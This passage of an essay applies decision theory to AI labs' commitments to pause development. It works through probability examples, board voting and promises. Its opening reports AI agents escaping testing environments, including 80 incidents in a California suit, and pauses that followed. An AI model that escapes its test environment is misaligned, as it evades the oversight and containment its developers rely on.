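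The chance that a lab will pause *given* a warning is no easier to estimate. Both of OpenAI's main pauses followed escapes, but that doesn't show how often an escape leads to a pause. *EconoTimes* also reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from testing environments. Two pauses for 80 escapes would be a rate of 2.5 per cent. The comparison is crude, because many of the 80 may have been minor or may have led to the same pause, but it shows that "a model escapes" is too broad a description of what makes OpenAI pause.

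OpenAI also changed its systems after each pause. Better barriers should lower the chance of another pause by making escapes rarer, while monitors that cover more of the work should raise it by catching more of the escapes that still happen. If a stop is automatic, whoever installed the mechanism made the choice, not later leaders, and the lab can estimate how often it will go off as it would for a smoke alarm.

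Past pauses are better evidence about length. One lasted two weeks, another eleven days, and Anthropic's is due to last at least six weeks. Such delays matter in an industry where, Amodei writes, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These pauses make another short one quite believable, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a lab would stop for two years, or stop while a rival was about to overtake it.

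Anthropic's record also shows the danger of relying on a company's stated conditions for a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as its protective measures held. Anthropic delayed that autumn even though no incident had occurred, because its leaders had adopted a higher standard. Anyone who had treated the August condition as a complete account of when Anthropic would slow down would have given that delay a low probability.

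A lab's leaders might pause because their beliefs change. People can't usually foresee what will convince them, but the Reflection principle limits how likely they can think such a change is. Suppose, with invented figures, that Amodei is now 90 per cent sure that it is possible to build AI safely, and would count as believing differently if his confidence fell to 50 per cent or below. His doubt is now 10 per cent, and by Reflection the doubt he expects to have next year must also average 10 per cent. If there were more than a 20 per cent chance that it would reach 50 per cent, that alone would push the average above 10 per cent. So he can be at most 20 per cent confident that he will have changed his mind by then. The same reasoning would let a lab's leaders set an upper limit on the probability of this kind of pause without estimating anything about their own choices.

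### Forecasting while drafting the rule

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice. A lab in that position is now choosing a rule that affects what its leaders will do later.

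Imagine a lab that is considering whether to commit itself to pausing if a certain danger sign appears in the coming year. It estimates that the sign has a 0.2 chance of appearing, with or without the rule. If the sign doesn't appear, there is a 0.05 chance that the lab will pause for some other reason. If it does appear, the lab will pause with probability 0.8 if it has adopted the rule and 0.3 if it hasn't. The overall chance of a pause is then:

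- with the rule, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20
- without the rule, 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10

Suppose a journalist asks how likely the lab is to pause next year, and a spokesman says 16 per cent. The lab puts the chance of a pause at 20 per cent if it adopts the rule and 10 per cent if it doesn't. By the formula used in the marathon example, the spokesman's answer commits the lab to a probability of (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.20 − 0.10), or 0.6, that it will adopt the rule. If the lab is still deliberating about the rule, this probability is an option-credence, which the strong thesis forbids. The lab can then give only the two conditional chances.

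The spokesman could reveal the same thing by saying how likely it is that a pause next year, if there is one, will have followed the danger sign. He would have to say 80 per cent (0.16/0.20) if he assumes the lab adopts the rule, and 60 per cent (0.06/0.10) if he assumes it doesn't. A single answer of 75 per cent would again imply a probability of 0.6 that the lab adopts the rule.

The spokesman can say that there is a 20 per cent chance of the danger sign only because the rule doesn't affect that chance. This assumption may be unrealistic, since researchers may look for the sign less eagerly if they know that finding it will oblige the lab to stop. Suppose the rule lowers the chance that they will find it to 15 per cent. The chance of a pause under the rule is then 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 16 per cent. The spokesman's 16 per cent would now mean that the lab was almost certain to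 adopt the rule, and under the strong thesis he could no longer give a single figure even for the danger sign.

With the original figures, the main positions allow the lab to make these statements about its chance of pausing:

| Position | Deciding today whether to pause | Forecasting a later pause, with no rule under discussion | Forecasting while drafting the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong thesis | No figure | Any figure the evidence supports | "20 per cent with the rule, 10 per cent without" |
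| Weak thesis only | Any figure except 0 and 100 per cent | Any figure the evidence supports | Any figure between 10 and 20 per cent, but neither of those two |
| Liu and Price | A figure from earlier, tentative deliberation | Any figure the evidence supports | A figure such as 16 per cent, if it rests on earlier, tentative deliberation |
| No ban | Any figure | Any figure the evidence supports | Any figure from 10 to 20 per cent |

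In 2007, Levi held a slightly milder position than the strong thesis in the table. He would allow the lab its 16 per cent figure, provided it didn't use the implied 0.6 to judge whether the rule was good.

The lab can decide whether to adopt the rule without estimating how likely it is to adopt it. The rule raises the chance of a pause by 10 percentage points, all in cases where the danger sign has appeared. It also reduces the chance that the lab will see the sign and carry on, from 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 per cent, to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If carrying on in those cases is worse than pausing, the lab should adopt the rule.

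The 16 per cent estimate matters for the lab's other decisions. Suppose the lab must decide this week whether to sign a contract for computing power, which is worth the money only if the chance of a pause is below 18 per cent. The contract would be a bad deal if the lab adopts the rule and a good one if it doesn't. The lab could decide on the rule first, but if it can't do so in time, a manager who estimates a 16 per cent chance of a pause has a reason to sign. A manager who follows the strong thesis has only the two conditional figures and no way to combine them. Signing would also give the lab a new motive to reject the rule, much as a bet on an act can alter the act.

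### Who is deliberating?

So far we have treated the lab as a single person, but the manager and the spokesman may have no say in whether it adopts the rule. Suppose a board of five will decide by majority vote. Two directors have said they will vote for the rule, and one has said she will vote against it. The fourth seems equally likely to vote either way, and the fifth is still deciding.

If the fifth director votes for the rule, it will pass. If she votes against it, it will pass only if the fourth votes for it, which has a probability of 0.5. Under the strong thesis, she can't say how likely she is to vote for the rule. But she can say that its chance of passing is between 50 and 100 per cent, so the chance of a pause is between 15 and 20 per cent. The other votes have halved the range. An analyst in the risk department, who has no vote, can be more precise. If he thinks the fifth director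 is 20 per cent likely to vote for the rule, its chance of passing is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, and the chance of a pause is 16 per cent.

The analyst may therefore have the credence that the strong thesis denies to the lab. A company's beliefs are presumably connected in some way to those of the people it employs to form them, and companies regularly publish their analysts' estimates as their own. So it would be odd to say that the lab has no view about its chance of pausing while its risk department is circulating one.

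This helps explain why Hájek finds the crowding-out thesis especially implausible for groups. He reports a common thought in its favour, that nobody can take the first-person view needed for deliberation and the third-person view needed for prediction at the same time, just as nobody can see the duck-rabbit drawing as both a duck and a rabbit at once. He answers that a person can have a credence without attending to it, so having one doesn't require any such way of seeing. The answer is simpler for a company, because one employee can deliberate while another predicts.

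The example also challenges Liu and Price's reply about the guest's phone. They set the phone aside because it shared no responsibility for the guest's decision, but the analyst is part of the company and shares the blame if his estimate leads it to take a reckless risk.

Levi's argument for the strong thesis, which concerns combined options, doesn't depend on how minds work, so it could also apply to a board that voted on the rule and on a bet about the rule at the same meeting. The board would choose the best combination, and its readiness to bet would reveal nothing about what it expected to do. Anyone who defines credences as betting rates could then insist that the board itself has no credence about the rule, whatever the analyst thinks. That definition was already doubtful for the diner, and it seems worse for a company, because we can also learn a company's opinions from its documents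 and departments.

A lab may also fail to carry out its plans because its leaders, staff and rules could all have changed by the time a danger sign appears. OpenAI used to say that it wouldn't release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that a revision of its framework that April allowed the company to consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. By August 2026 the company was planning another revision.

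One could regard the lab as a single agent changing its mind, or as a series of leaders who inherit one another's resolutions. Which view one takes hardly affects the crowding-out thesis, since most of its defenders allow the forecast either way. A company can also easily meet Ramsey's requirement that a person dissociate her future self from her present one, because the people who run it in five years may well be strangers to those who run it now.

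A lab can predict its future leaders' conduct as it would a stranger's, but it is still responsible for what they do. If next year's leaders ignore the danger sign, they can't excuse themselves by saying that other people made the commitment. A company is still legally bound by its contracts when its directors change, and the public has good reason to view its promises the same way. This year's leaders are also responsible, because they knew they were leaving the decision to others.

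### Promising to pause and predicting a pause

When an AI lab says "We will pause if the danger sign appears", it sounds like a promise. If the lab adds that there is a 60 per cent chance it will pause in that event, it seems to withdraw part of the promise.

A lab that promises to pause if the sign appears can easily say that its overall chance of pausing next year is 20 per cent, because most of the doubt is about whether the sign will appear. The lab would find it harder to explain why its chance of pausing *given* the sign is only 60 per cent, or even 80 per cent, as in the example. Marušić and Schwenkler would presumably find "we'll pause, though there is a 20 per cent chance that we won't" as incoherent as the runner's version.

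The reason for the missing 20 per cent matters. The lab may expect some apparent danger signs to turn out to be faulty readings, which it never meant to stop for. It can write that exception into the promise and keep its word every time. Or the lab may expect that its leaders will sometimes see a real sign and decide that the competition is too close to stop. Then the doubt is about whether they will keep the promise, and anyone relying on it would want to know that.

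A lab might also technically keep its promise but avoid the pause by never concluding that the sign has appeared. OpenAI, to its credit, acted on the mere possibility that Astra was Critical, but a less careful company could have kept testing for months. If a lab always paused after acknowledging the sign, but acknowledged it only four times in five, its chance of pausing when the sign appeared would still be about 80 per cent, and all the doubt would be about whether it would acknowledge the sign. Amodei's condition is especially vulnerable to this, because only Anthropic's leaders can say whether they believe that AI can't be built safely.

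Announcing a forecast can also change how likely it is to come true. Suppose a rival will pause alongside the lab only if it thinks the lab is at least 75 per cent likely to pause when the sign appears. The lab's leaders would be 80 per cent likely to pause if they could count on the rival, and 60 per cent likely if they couldn't. If the lab announces 80 per cent and the rival believes it, the rival will join in and the forecast will be correct. If the lab announces 60 per cent, the rival won't join in, and that forecast will be correct too. Like Velleman's patient, whose treatment works only if he is confident in it, the lab will have evidence for whichever answer it gives. Its spokesman therefore chooses which probability will be correct by announcing it, even if he thinks he is only reporting it.

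That is a reason to be careful about publishing a low forecast, but it doesn't justify publishing a false one. If a lab's true probability of pausing is 60 per cent whatever its rival does, announcing 80 per cent would lead the rival to give up ground because of a pause that may never come. It would similarly mislead a government that decides not to legislate because a company has promised to restrain itself. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for stock market listings, as *The Next Web* notes. Shareholders would also want to know how often the company might stop work on its next product.

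These people don't need the lab to predict the choice it is now making. The lab can tell them that, if the danger sign appears, its chance of pausing is 80 per cent with the rule and 30 per cent without it. Even the strong thesis permits the lab to say this while it is drafting the rule. They can then estimate how likely the lab is to adopt the rule and combine the figures. A lab that refuses to give any number because the decision is still open is therefore withholding more than the thesis requires.

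The 30 per cent might embarrass the lab, but it is also the best argument for the rule. If the lab's leaders could rely on themselves to pause when the sign appeared, the rule would add little. Because they probably can't, they have reason to give up some control over the later decision, as Hieronymi's mother does when she lets her partner take over. The 80 per cent may also be a reason to go beyond a written rule. Amodei has proposed that AI companies bring in outside evaluators with the same sort of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. Evaluators who can see the danger sign make it harder for a company to avoid acknowledging it. If they raised the lab's chance of pausing from 80 to 90 per cent, the chance that it would see the sign and carry on would fall from 4 per cent to 2.
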